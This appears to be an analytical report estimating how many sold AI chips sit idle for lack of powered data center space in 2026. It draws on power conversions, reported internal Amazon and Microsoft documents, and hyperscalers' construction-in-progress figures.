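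Skilled workers are scarce as well. At Abilene, cloud companies have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site, and some now order prefabricated sections to reduce on-site work. Older data centers can't always relieve the capacity shortage. According to McGonnell, many have spare space and power, but new GPU racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts each and reinforced floors. Most of these buildings would need an expensive refit to cool the racks.

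### Converting chips to gigawatts

The power that a group of chips needs is:

facility power = number of chips × server watts per chip × IT overhead × facility ratio

One million GB300s, at 1,944 watts each plus 14% for other computing equipment, draw 2.2 GW of IT power at peak load. With a facility ratio (total power divided by IT power) of 1.2, total demand is about 2.7 GW.

Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. At a ratio of 1.4, the same GPUs need 3.1 GW. Epoch AI's full ranges are 1.00 to 1.35 for the overhead and 1.1 to 1.7 for the ratio, so the GPUs could need from 2.1 GW to 4.5 GW.

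The conversion works well for a building with known contents. Building 1 at Abilene has about 50,000 GB200 GPUs, each using 1,833 watts of server power. With the usual overhead, that comes to 104 MW of IT power. *Where are all the data centers*, a May 2026 article in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter skeptical of the AI boom, cites people with direct knowledge of the site who put the building's IT power at about 103 MW.

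The same article mistakenly equates 2.96 GW of IT power with about 284,600 H100 GPUs. That works out to 10,400 watts per GPU, which is roughly the power of a whole server with eight H100s. The correct number is about 2 million GPUs, seven times as many.

Confusing IT power with facility power causes smaller errors. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At puts xAI's Colossus 1 at around 300 MW and rejects Epoch AI's figure of 425 MW. By Epoch AI's method, the data center's 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs need about 350 MW of IT power, or about 425 MW for the whole facility at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.2. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what each figure includes.

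### Recent sales in gigawatts

NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 80% to 85% of NVIDIA's data center revenue comes from computing products and the rest from networking, and that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of the computing revenue. It also estimates that NVIDIA earns $38,000 to $49,000 in revenue per GB300. At the midpoint of each range, the quarter's sales equal about 2 million GB300s. The table applies the same method to the two previous quarters. The July figure comes from NVIDIA (2026), and the April figure is 92% of NVIDIA's total revenue.

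| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Equivalent in GB300 GPUs | IT power | Facility power at a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | About $75 billion | 1.4 million | 3.1 GW | 3.7 GW |
| July 26, 2026 | $89.0 billion | 1.7 million | 3.7 GW | 4.4 GW |
| October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | 2.0 million | 4.4 GW | 5.3 GW |
| Total | About $272 billion | 5.0 million | 11.2 GW | 13.4 GW |

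The prices and revenue shares are from 2025, and NVIDIA now also sells Vera Rubin systems, so the GPU counts are rough. The power figures, however, depend only on how much customers pay per watt. If a Vera Rubin GPU cost twice as much as a GB300 and used twice the power, they would stay the same. If customers now pay 20% more per watt, they should be about 17% lower. The extremes of Epoch AI's price and revenue ranges give 4.4 to 6.3 GW of facility power for the latest quarter.

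In the last quarter of 2025, NVIDIA shipped 65.5% of the computing capacity sold by the five largest vendors, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If NVIDIA accounted for the same share of power demand in 2026, all the chips sold from late January to late October, including other vendors', need about 17 GW of IT power, or 20 GW of total facility power.

The total also includes chips sold earlier. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, based on their rated power of about 12 GW multiplied by 2.5 to cover everything else in a data center. That multiplier is high for a big cloud company. In its work on AI developers' computing power, Epoch AI multiplies rated chip power by 1.74 to get IT power. This gives 21 GW for the same chips, and applying a facility ratio of 1.2 raises it to 25 GW. The total for all chips sold by late October 2026 is then about 45 GW,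 excluding most of January's sales.

### How much planned capacity is late

In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported a forecast by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 GW due to open in 2026 across about 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year*.

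Sightline Climate also reviewed 2025 and found that 26% of the capacity expected that year was late, and that another 10% of projects had pushed back their opening dates. These findings are stronger evidence than a forecast. However, Latitude Media gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects, which could be quite different from a share of capacity if large projects are late more often.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 is late or canceled. They argue that Sightline Climate mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, many of which were never likely to open in 2026. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. They add that over six months, SemiAnalysis's capacity forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5% for leased ones.

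SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in dismissing cheaper ones, but it is right to object to counting mere announcements. In June 2025, one Texas developer announced a 400 MW campus with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for customers. The campus did not open on time, but the delay leaves no chips idle. Stable forecasts don't prove that projects are on time, though, because SemiAnalysis already allows for delays. A site can open months after its developer's date without changing the forecasts.

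The 2025 figure gives a rough idea of how many chips late sites could hold up. Chips sold from February to October 2026 need about 2.3 GW of new facility power a month. If 26% of them were meant for sites that opened three months late, and all of these arrived on the original schedule, then by Little's law, chips needing 1.8 GW would be waiting at any time because of late sites. That is 4% of the 45 GW needed by all chips sold. If the sites were nine months late, the share would be 12%. Operators who hear of a delay early enough can postpone deliveries, which would lower both shares.

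### Comparing sold chips with operating capacity

Company reports cover only part of the capacity that opens each quarter. Microsoft has reported adding about 1 GW a quarter, and CoreWeave added about 0.5 GW in the second quarter of 2026. The chips that all vendors sold in the quarter to April 2026 need about 5.7 GW. The rest of that capacity could be at sites run by Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and many smaller companies.

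Industry totals can be just as incomplete. According to Latitude Media, the 16 GW planned for 2026 was nearly triple what was built in 2025, which implies about 5.5 GW for 2025. Vendors sold about 13 million H100e that year. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt of IT power, which is close to Epoch AI's figures for NVIDIA and Google chips, those chips need about 16 GW of facility power. The 5.5 GW covers only about a third of that, probably because Sightline Climate's list leaves out much of the capacity that cloud companies build for themselves.

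Figures for leased space give an even larger gap. Where's Your Ed At cites the property firm CBRE, which found that occupied capacity in primary markets grew by only 2.5 GW in 2025. That figure excludes sites outside those markets, such as xAI's in Memphis. It can also include halls of ordinary servers, which would make the shortage of space for AI chips look smaller.

Epoch AI's database is a better basis for late 2026 because it covers AI data centers specifically. It lists 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overhead. This is probably live capacity, since the five largest planned sites alone would eventually have 9.1 GW of IT power. If so, worldwide capacity would be about 44 GW, because Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That is almost the same as the 45 GW that all the chips sold need.

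This close match is weak evidence that nearly every chip is running. With a facility ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.2, the sold chips would need 53 GW, and 44 GW would power only 83% of them. The uncertainty about coverage matters more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, which puts worldwide capacity between 26 GW and 68 GW. At 26 GW, more than 40% of the chips would have no power, while at 68 GW there would be a large surplus of capacity.

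The comparison may also be partly circular. To calculate its database's coverage, Epoch AI needs an estimate of all the AI computing power in operation. It probably derives this from chip sales and an assumed deployment lag. If so, the 44 GW figure already depends on an assumption about how many chips are not yet running. The coverage estimate is also for computing power, but the calculation applies it to watts. Sites outside the database may have older chips that need more power for the same amount of computing, in which case worldwide capacity is above 44 GW.

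Changes in the database over time are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI has published another total of 19.6 GW for 96 sites. The extra 0.8 GW in the larger total could come from new buildings or from adding three sites that had been running for years. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% with 86 sites, so the number of sites has since grown by 15% while coverage has barely changed.

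The comparison should exclude planned capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 and should eventually have 1,925 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of a planned 1,531 MW. Using the planned figures would overstate the two sites' combined capacity by 74% and could hide many chips that have shipped but are not yet running.

Measuring actual electricity use leads to the opposite error. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If all the chips sold by October 2026 were running, they would need 45 GW of capacity but draw 27 to 36 GW on average. An analyst who compared the 45 GW with metered electricity use would wrongly conclude that 20% to 40% of the chips were not yet running.

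New chips can also replace old ones, using power that is already connected. One megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s or 450 GB300s, and the GB300s provide about 65% more computing power in total. A company that made this swap would buy chips without opening any new capacity, so an analyst counting only new sites would wrongly conclude that the GB300s were not yet running. The effect is probably small so far, because Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use.

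The comparison is more useful for a single company that discloses both its chips and its power, because the analyst doesn't have to guess how many sites are missing. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial product, tracks more than 5,000 data centers and compares each operator's chip shipments with its available power to try to identify where and when power will run short. An operator short of power in one region may be able to send the chips to another, so a local shortage doesn't show how many chips are in storage.

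## Internal documents and executives' statements on idle hardware

Cloud companies don't publish how many racks they have in storage, so outsiders have to rely on executives' remarks and internal documents that reach journalists. The best-known examples come from Microsoft and Amazon, and none includes a count of stored chips.

### Nadella on chips that Microsoft couldn't plug in

In late 2025, the host of the BG2 podcast asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether he agreed with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he replied that the biggest issue was "not a compute glut, but it's power", along with building fast enough near a power supply. A company that can't do that, he said, could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I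 can't plug in".

Nadella's sentence begins as a hypothetical and ends in the first person. Techzine and Notebookcheck's *The GPU war is over* both took it to mean that Microsoft already had GPUs in storage because it lacked warm shells. They are probably right, since Nadella was describing a problem Microsoft had at the time.

Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long. "A bunch" could mean a few hundred racks or several thousand. Vendors had sold about 16.5 million H100e by the end of September 2025, so Microsoft would have needed about 900 idle GB200 racks, worth $2.7 billion, to lower the worldwide operational share by one percentage point. Nadella also had a reason to emphasize power, because investors were worried about a glut and idle chips are less alarming when the cause is a power shortage rather than weak demand.

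He had made a similar remark on the same podcast in December 2024. "I am power [constrained], yes, I'm not chip-supply constrained," he said, as quoted in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024). He didn't mention idle chips, and a company short of power can postpone deliveries. By late 2025, Nadella was describing a worse situation, in which the chips had arrived before the buildings were ready.

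In 2024 he had expected Microsoft to be "in better shape going into 2026". One reason it wasn't may be that it paused some data center projects in early 2025. Amy Hood, then chief financial officer, feared building too much, and many executives later regretted the pause, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. The power shortage therefore lasted at least most of a year, but individual chips need not have waited that long, because new racks can keep arriving at a warehouse while older ones leave for finished buildings.

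### Amazon's Early Rack Receipt

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails from August about a new process called Early Rack Receipt. Under it, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, takes ownership of finished racks before they reach the data center where they will run. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks this way in August, according to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*. In one email, AWS projected another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future".

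Some AWS sites had space for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so Amazon put the racks in intermediate warehouses. According to one email, at least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the new racks.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company regularly stores finished hardware near its sites. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as calling this "best business practice". The spokesperson denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a workable plan for installing the racks, according to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026). The denial and the email could both be accurate, because one team may have had no schedule in August while other teams did, or Amazon may have drawn one up later.

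The $5 billion and $3 billion figures are the value of racks that Amazon expected to receive early, not of racks left idle by a power shortage. A rack counts the same toward these totals whether it is installed two weeks after delivery or waits until spring. The figures in the emails are forecasts, so actual deliveries may have been larger or smaller.

#### Who owns the rack while it waits

Before the AI boom, AWS took ownership of a rack only when the supplier delivered it to a data center. 龙 writes in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都"缺电"，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that Amazon also used to pay only after installation, so suppliers bore the cost of equipment in transit. Amazon changed these terms because it feared that suppliers would give scarce hardware to someone else. It seems to have done so reluctantly, since Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs its AI infrastructure, said that Amazon benefits from spending capital as late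 as possible.

The change of ownership doesn't necessarily lengthen the deployment lag. Suppose NVIDIA sells GPUs to a server maker in July, the server maker finishes the rack on September 1, and the data center has power on December 1. Amazon now owns the rack from September, whereas the server maker would previously have kept it until December. Either way, NVIDIA records its revenue in July and the GPUs start running on the same day. The share of Amazon's own GPUs that are operational falls, because Amazon now owns idle racks that its suppliers would have held, but the worldwide share stays the same.

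Amazon's early receipt of racks would reduce the stock of chips running worldwide if another company could have installed those racks sooner. It would also lengthen the deployment lag if Amazon bought complete racks directly from NVIDIA, because NVIDIA would then record the revenue earlier. The published accounts of the emails don't say who sells the racks to Amazon.

#### Converting $3 billion a month into chips

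Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with neoclouds like Nebius, CoreWeave* and TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* both put the price of a GB300 rack at about $3 million. At that price, $3 billion buys 1,000 racks with 72,000 GPUs, or about 180,000 H100e. The servers alone need about 140 MW. With other computing equipment and a facility ratio of 1.2, Amazon would have to find about 190 MW of site capacity every month to run the racks.

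By Little's law, the number of racks in storage equals the rate at which racks arrive multiplied by their average wait. The table assumes that Amazon keeps receiving $3 billion of racks a month and that every rack waits equally long. The last column assumes worldwide sales of about 40 million H100e by the end of October 2026, based on the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and growth by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

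| Wait per rack | Value in storage | Racks | GPUs | Server power | H100e | Share of all H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $3 billion | 1,000 | 72,000 | 140 MW | 180,000 | 0.5% |
| Three months | $9 billion | 3,000 | 216,000 | 420 MW | 540,000 | 1.4% |
| Six months | $18 billion | 6,000 | 432,000 | 840 MW | 1.1 million | 2.7% |

Early deliveries alone could not have brought Amazon to the six-month row by October. If the forecasts were accurate, Amazon received about $11 billion of racks early from August to October. That is 3,700 racks with 264,000 GPUs, or 1.7% of the H100e sold worldwide, and the share in storage would be lower if Amazon had installed any of them. Racks that Amazon was already storing in July would add to this, but nobody has published their number.

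The waits probably varied, since only some sites lacked power. If one rack in five waited six months and the others waited two weeks, the average wait would be about 1.6 months. After six months of deliveries at this rate, Amazon would have about 1,600 racks in storage. Those racks would hold 115,000 GPUs, or 0.7% of the worldwide total measured in H100e.

A higher price per rack would reduce all these quantities except the dollar values. ServeTheHome suggests about $3.7 million for a GB200 rack and somewhat more for a GB300. At $3.7 million each, $3 billion would buy about 810 racks, containing 58,000 GPUs. The power needed per rack is less uncertain. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* lists 132 kW of output from a rack's power shelves, 6% below the 140 kW used here.

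#### How much of Amazon's buying this covers

The early deliveries may include most of Amazon's ordinary purchases from NVIDIA. AWS agreed to deploy 2 million GPUs by July 2028, or about 83,000 a month, and $3 billion a month buys 72,000. Deliveries under that agreement will be uneven, and many of the chips will be newer than the GB300. Still, the similar size suggests that Amazon now uses Early Rack Receipt for its NVIDIA rack purchases generally, rather than only for racks it can't install yet. The larger amount in August could be a one-time effect of Amazon taking over racks that suppliers had already finished.

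Amazon is also installing AI chips quickly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on October 29 that it installs one about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 185,000 a month, or 2.6 times the number of GPUs in the early deliveries. Jassy added that customers take the capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it (鲍, 2026, *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*).

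Jassy didn't say how many of those chips were GB300s, and Amazon also installs large numbers of its own Trainium chips. If 72,000 of the 185,000 were GB300s, the number in storage would stay constant. If only 40,000 were, another 32,000 GPUs would go into storage each month.

According to a Financial Times report that 龙 cites, Amazon was looking to sell about $8 billion of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips to outside investors and lease them back. The Financial Times' sources said the chips were already deployed at more than ten data centers in five states, so they can't be the racks in the warehouses. 龙 points out that the $8 billion equals the early deliveries expected in August and September combined, but this is probably a coincidence.

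### The Guardian's count of Microsoft's chips

In August 2026, the Guardian cited internal Microsoft documents in reporting that the company had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed. eWEEK's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) dates the count to mid-2026. The count was less than half of what some analysts had projected, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026).

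The projections of more than 4 million chips estimate how many chips Microsoft's data centers could run, not how many it bought. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) explains that they come from dividing Microsoft's data center power by the power needed per chip. A shortfall of half could therefore mean either that Microsoft has empty buildings or that it has unused chips in warehouses.

The answer depends mainly on how much of the power goes to AI. The table shows the two assumptions behind the projections. The last row shows the result of applying the same method to a figure Bloomberg published in September.

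| Assumption | AI capacity | Chips at about 1,560 watts each |
|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's data centers run AI chips | 10 GW | 6.4 million |
| Microsoft had 1.23 GW of AI capacity in 2024, and the 5 GW added since is all for AI | 6.2 GW | 4 million |
| Bloomberg's figure for AI chips is correct | 2 GW | 1.3 million |

The 10 GW figure adds 5 GW from a 2024 internal presentation to 5 GW of growth that Microsoft has reported since. ServerNews notes that nobody has shown that all of these data centers support AI.

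A Microsoft representative said that the Guardian's estimates were based on wrong assumptions and that the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own and those of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Microsoft didn't identify those assumptions or publish its own number. Its objection appears to concern the projected totals, so it doesn't settle whether 2.2 million is right.

Bloomberg supports Microsoft on one important point by reporting that only about 2 GW of the company's roughly 12 GW of data center capacity is for AI chips. As an example of where the rest goes, 李 cites a site near Atlanta that should gain about 300 MW in 2026, mostly for ordinary processors. If Bloomberg is right, the projections of 4 million and 6.4 million assumed three to five times as much AI capacity as Microsoft has, and the chips that seem to be missing may never have existed.

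#### Do 2.2 million chips fit in 2 GW?

The two reports aren't fully consistent. By Epoch AI's power figures, 2 GW of IT power can run about 1.4 million H100s or 900,000 GB300s, both well short of 2.2 million. If the 2 GW also has to power the cooling, it can run even fewer.

Older and smaller chips could explain part of the difference. Microsoft has many A100s, which use less power than H100s. Bloomberg's figure may also count only the power of the chips themselves. An H100 on its own uses about 700 watts, so 2.2 million of them would need 1.5 GW.

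The reports may also cover different data centers. Bloomberg's 12 GW includes sites that Microsoft owns or leases but excludes capacity rented from specialized AI cloud companies (often called neoclouds) such as CoreWeave, as Parekh (2026) also notes in *'Business as Usual' in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161*. If the internal documents count chips rented from neoclouds, those chips are part of the 2.2 million but use none of the 2 GW.

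#### The count that barely changed

Sources at Microsoft also told the Guardian that the total number of AI chips had barely changed in a year. This is hard to reconcile with the company's reports of adding about 1 GW of capacity a quarter, unless nearly all of that capacity was for other computing or the new chips replaced old ones.

Replacing old chips with newer ones can add a lot of computing power without changing the number of chips. If Microsoft replaced 100,000 H100s with as many GB300s, its computing power would rise by about 150,000 H100e. There is some evidence that Microsoft is retiring hardware. Lockwood notes in *Microsoft supercomputers* that 19,200 older A100 GPUs appeared on eBay in October 2026. That is under 1% of 2.2 million, so Microsoft would have had to retire many more for replacement to explain a flat count.

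Older figures are too vague to serve as a check. Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million chips installed by the end of 2024, but it may not have met that target. An earlier leaked document, described in DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year*, reported that the number of installed chips had more than doubled in half a year but gave no total. Microsoft added a net 400,000 chips over the following year and a half if it met its 2024 target, and more if it fell short.

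The reports also disagree about what is limiting Microsoft. International Business Times blames a shortage of chips, which would mean that few were in storage. eWEEK blames a shortage of buildings with power, as does Nadella. The count of 2.2 million is consistent with both explanations.

#### The missing Blackwell chips

The documents' figure for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips is better evidence of a delay. ServerNews reports that Microsoft should have had about 1 million of them, judging from NVIDIA's public statements, but had installed fewer than half. If the estimate is right, more than 500,000 GPUs were missing from the count of installed chips. That is over 1.25 million H100e, or about 4% of what vendors had sold worldwide by mid-2026, a larger share than in any of the Amazon scenarios above.

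Bloomberg's figure makes such a shortfall plausible. A million GB200 GPUs would need about 2.1 GW of IT power, slightly more than the capacity Microsoft reportedly has for AI chips. So Microsoft could not have run a million Blackwells in its own and leased buildings. Some could have been in storage or at neoclouds, or Microsoft could have bought fewer than a million.

Rented chips could account for part of the gap, if the outside estimate includes them and the internal count doesn't. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft has signed $33 billion of deals with neoclouds. The largest, a $19.4 billion agreement with Nebius, covers about 100,000 GB300 GPUs for Microsoft's internal teams. If the other deals cost as much per GPU, the total would be about 170,000 GPUs, or a third of the gap. Some of these GPUs may not have been running by mid-2026. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*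 reports that Microsoft has also contracted for billions of dollars of capacity from Oracle, so rented chips could explain more than a third of the gap.

Another possibility is that the documents omit chips that Microsoft runs for OpenAI. ServerNews reports that some data centers linked to OpenAI may not appear in them. To account for the whole shortfall, the omitted sites would need to have more than 1 GW of IT power, more than xAI had at Colossus 2 in November 2026. The documents would have to leave out several large sites, so this probably explains only part of the shortfall.

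The estimate of 1 million could also be too high. It is an outsider's inference, because neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft says how many Blackwell chips Microsoft has bought. The definition of a chip could also double the count, since an internal list of 500,000 two-GPU GB200 modules would describe the same hardware as an outside estimate of 1 million GPUs.

Estimates of earlier purchases don't reveal a surplus either. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips in 2024, according to Confino. Adding the full million Blackwells gives about 1.5 million chips, fewer than the 2.2 million installed. A surplus is still possible, because that total leaves out Hoppers bought in other years and all chips from other vendors.

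Some of the missing Blackwells were probably being prepared for service. Microsoft's large Fairwater data center in Wisconsin wasn't running in May 2026 and became fully operational in June. Chips there that spring had been sold but weren't yet available to users, and a count of installed chips may or may not have included them.

If Microsoft had bought 1 million Blackwells and was running half of them, the delay can be roughly estimated with the formula for the operational share. It would be about 7.6 months if Microsoft's total Blackwell purchases had tripled in a year, and about 5.2 months if they had grown fivefold. They probably more than tripled, because the chips had gone on sale only in late 2024. Both estimates are longer than the three months or less that CoreWeave has reported for installation, but they also include time at the server maker. The delay would be shorter if some of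 the chips counted as idle were already running at neoclouds or at sites for OpenAI.

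## What balance sheets, continued buying and rental prices imply

Company accounts, chip sales and rental prices cover more of the industry than leaked documents and executives' remarks, which cover one company at a time. But these figures are in dollars, so an analyst has to infer how many chips are waiting and for how long.

### Assets not yet in service

When a company buys a rack or starts a building, it records the cost as an asset. Until the asset is ready for use, the company lists the cost as construction in progress, which some companies call assets not yet in service. Once the asset enters service, the company moves the cost to a category such as servers or buildings and begins to depreciate it, charging part of the cost against profit each year. Depreciation starts only then because it is meant to spread the cost over the years in which the asset helps to earn revenue.

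Stored racks can therefore use up cash while barely affecting profit. A $3 million rack with a five-year life costs $50,000 a month in depreciation once it is running. If it first spends six months in a warehouse, the company postpones $300,000 of depreciation, although the rack may be losing market value as newer chips arrive. 龙 suspects that most stored racks are recorded as construction in progress for this reason.

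Companies can also add some of the interest on construction to the cost of the asset instead of deducting it from profit. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), treated $363 million of interest this way in the quarter to June 2026, up from $92 million a year earlier.

Alphabet lists its waiting assets separately. They rose by $44.2 billion, or 56%, from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $122.8 billion on June 30, 2026. Over the same period, its technical infrastructure in service, which includes servers, network equipment and data centers, grew by a similar amount, $43.5 billion.

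Alphabet plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). CoreWeave's most recent comparable figure is from September 2025, when data centers were running late, as Alpha Spread notes.

| Company and date | Assets not yet in service | Capital spending for the year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 30, 2026 | $122.8 billion | $195–205 billion (planned) | 60–63% |
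| CoreWeave, September 30, 2025 | $6.9 billion | About $14.9 billion | 46% |

Assets not yet in service equal about seven months of capital expenditure at Alphabet and five and a half months at CoreWeave. The ratios are only roughly comparable, because CoreWeave counts equipment as capital expenditure only once it enters service.

The assets in both ratios include unfinished buildings, so neither ratio measures how long chips wait. Alphabet expects about 60% of its 2026 spending to go to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. At $200 billion a year, that is $10 billion a month for servers and $6.7 billion for the rest. If the average dollar spent on data centers and networking waits 12 months, that spending accounts for $80 billion of the $122.8 billion. The remaining $43 billion equals 4.3 months of server purchases.

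The result depends heavily on the 12 months assumed for data centers and networking. With nine months, the servers' wait rises to 6.3 months, and with 18 months it falls to about a week. Alphabet's spending has also been rising, so the calculation probably overstates the buildings' part and understates the servers' wait. The servers include Google's own TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary machines, and some were probably being installed on June 30.

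### Zitron's $200 billion of stored GPUs

Ed Zitron makes a much larger claim in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) argues that NVIDIA's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies, and that the GPUs "take years to install". Zitron puts construction in progress at over $374 billion and estimates that more than $200 billion of it is stored GPUs. An earlier article in the newsletter suggested that millions of GPUs might be in warehouses.

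The $374 billion is plausible. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta should together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (Nusca, 2026). The $374 billion is just over half of that, and Alphabet's waiting assets alone would make up a third of the $374 billion.

GPUs would have to make up at least 53% of the $374 billion of construction in progress to be worth $200 billion. Servers make up 60% of Alphabet's planned spending. If they made up the same share of construction in progress, they would be worth $224 billion, and excluding ordinary servers could bring the total close to $200 billion.

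However, servers' share of construction in progress matches their share of spending only if they wait as long as buildings do. Suppose a company spends 60% of its money on servers that wait three months and 40% on buildings and other equipment that wait 12. Servers would then make up only 27% of its construction in progress. That share of $374 billion is $102 billion, including racks that technicians are already installing.

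Amazon probably has a great deal of money in unfinished buildings. 龙 cites data from Cleanview Research showing that Amazon is developing 44 GW of data center capacity in the United States, more than three times the 13.9 GW it already operates. Some of that capacity may be little more than land and permits, but projects being built add to the "construction in progress" on Amazon's balance sheet long before any chips arrive.

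Companies also classify their assets differently, so no single GPU share suits all of them:

- A company that leases its data centers can own the racks without owning the unfinished building, so GPUs may dominate its construction in progress. CoreWeave leases most of its sites, and Fortune reports that GPUs make up most of its $46.7 billion of property and equipment.
- Alphabet records TPU systems that it plans to sell as inventory, while those for its own data centers can count as assets not yet in service.
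- CoreWeave seems to move some servers out of construction in progress before customers can use them, so its figure can miss part of the wait.
- When a buyer takes ownership earlier, as Amazon now does with some racks, its construction in progress rises even if the racks start running on the same day.

#### How long the GPUs would have to wait

At $3 million per rack, $200 billion buys about 67,000 racks. They would hold 4.8 million GPUs, or 12 million H100e, about 38% of all that vendors had sold by mid-2026. Running them would take about 13 GW of facility capacity. The comparison of chips with data center power can't rule out a backlog of this size, because its least favorable case left more than 40% of the sold chips without power.

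Part of that $200 billion would be waiting even if nothing had gone wrong. NVIDIA sold about $85 billion of data center products in the 13 weeks to June 30, 2026. If every product took a quarter to start running, about $85 billion worth would be waiting at any time, although server makers would hold some of it.

Adding up NVIDIA's sales backward from June 30 gives the length of the wait. NVIDIA's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to late July and about $75 billion in the quarter before. The table assumes that revenue grew by the same factor, about 1.19, in every earlier quarter. The companies in Zitron's total don't buy everything NVIDIA sells, so the last column assumes that they buy two-thirds of it.

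| GPUs as a share of the $374 billion | Value of waiting GPUs | Wait if these companies buy all of NVIDIA's output | Wait if they buy two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 billion | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 25% | $94 billion | 3.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 40% | $150 billion | 5.6 months | 9.4 months |
| 53% (Zitron's estimate) | $200 billion | 8 months | 14 months |

Zitron's own estimate implies a wait of 8 to 14 months, far longer than CoreWeave's figures but not "years". If these companies buy two-thirds of NVIDIA's output, a two-year wait would require about $270 billion of stored GPUs, or 72% of all construction in progress. The table assumes every GPU waits equally long, so the mean could be higher if a small group had waited years.

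If GPUs make up about a quarter of the totals, that is consistent with a wait of three to five months, which doesn't imply an unusual backlog. The totals don't separate GPUs from buildings, so we can't use them alone to tell whether this or Zitron's version is more accurate.

#### The evidence from Microsoft

Zitron also relies on the count of 2.2 million accelerators at Microsoft, which he investigated with the Guardian. He says those chips had a combined capacity of 1.993 GW and represented about $50 billion of GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. The capacity matches Bloomberg's figure of about 2 GW for AI chips. Zitron believes most of the GPUs in Microsoft's buildout are in storage.

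For this to be true when measured by value, Microsoft would have to have more than $50 billion of GPUs in storage, or about 1.2 million GB300s. The outside estimate of Blackwell chips missing from Microsoft's count was just over 500,000, and some of those may have been running at other cloud companies.

The 1.993 GW is also only about 906 watts per chip. Epoch AI allots 1,275 watts to each H100, including its share of the server's power, so Zitron's figure probably covers mainly the chips. If so, Microsoft's AI servers need well over 2 GW, which makes it less plausible that almost none of its recent capacity is for AI.

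### Would companies keep buying chips they couldn't install?

Epoch AI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from NVIDIA's healthy sales growth, inferring that the industry probably had no severe bottleneck in the recent past. If a lack of power or buildings delayed installation across the industry for long enough, customers would eventually buy fewer chips.

This inference takes time to become reliable, because sales can keep growing while a backlog builds. NVIDIA's data center revenue was about $272 billion over the three quarters to late October 2026. If customers had installed only $63 billion of hardware in each of those quarters, roughly what NVIDIA sold in the quarter before them, their stock of uninstalled hardware would have grown by $83 billion in nine months. NVIDIA's reported sales would have been the same.

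At the same growth rate, installation would have to stay flat for between four and five quarters to build up $200 billion of extra hardware this way. That is hard to reconcile with growth at individual companies. CoreWeave's active power more than tripled in the year to June 2026, and Oracle delivered almost twice as many GPUs at Abilene from June to August as in the three months before. Installation could still have grown more slowly than sales, which would have created a smaller backlog.

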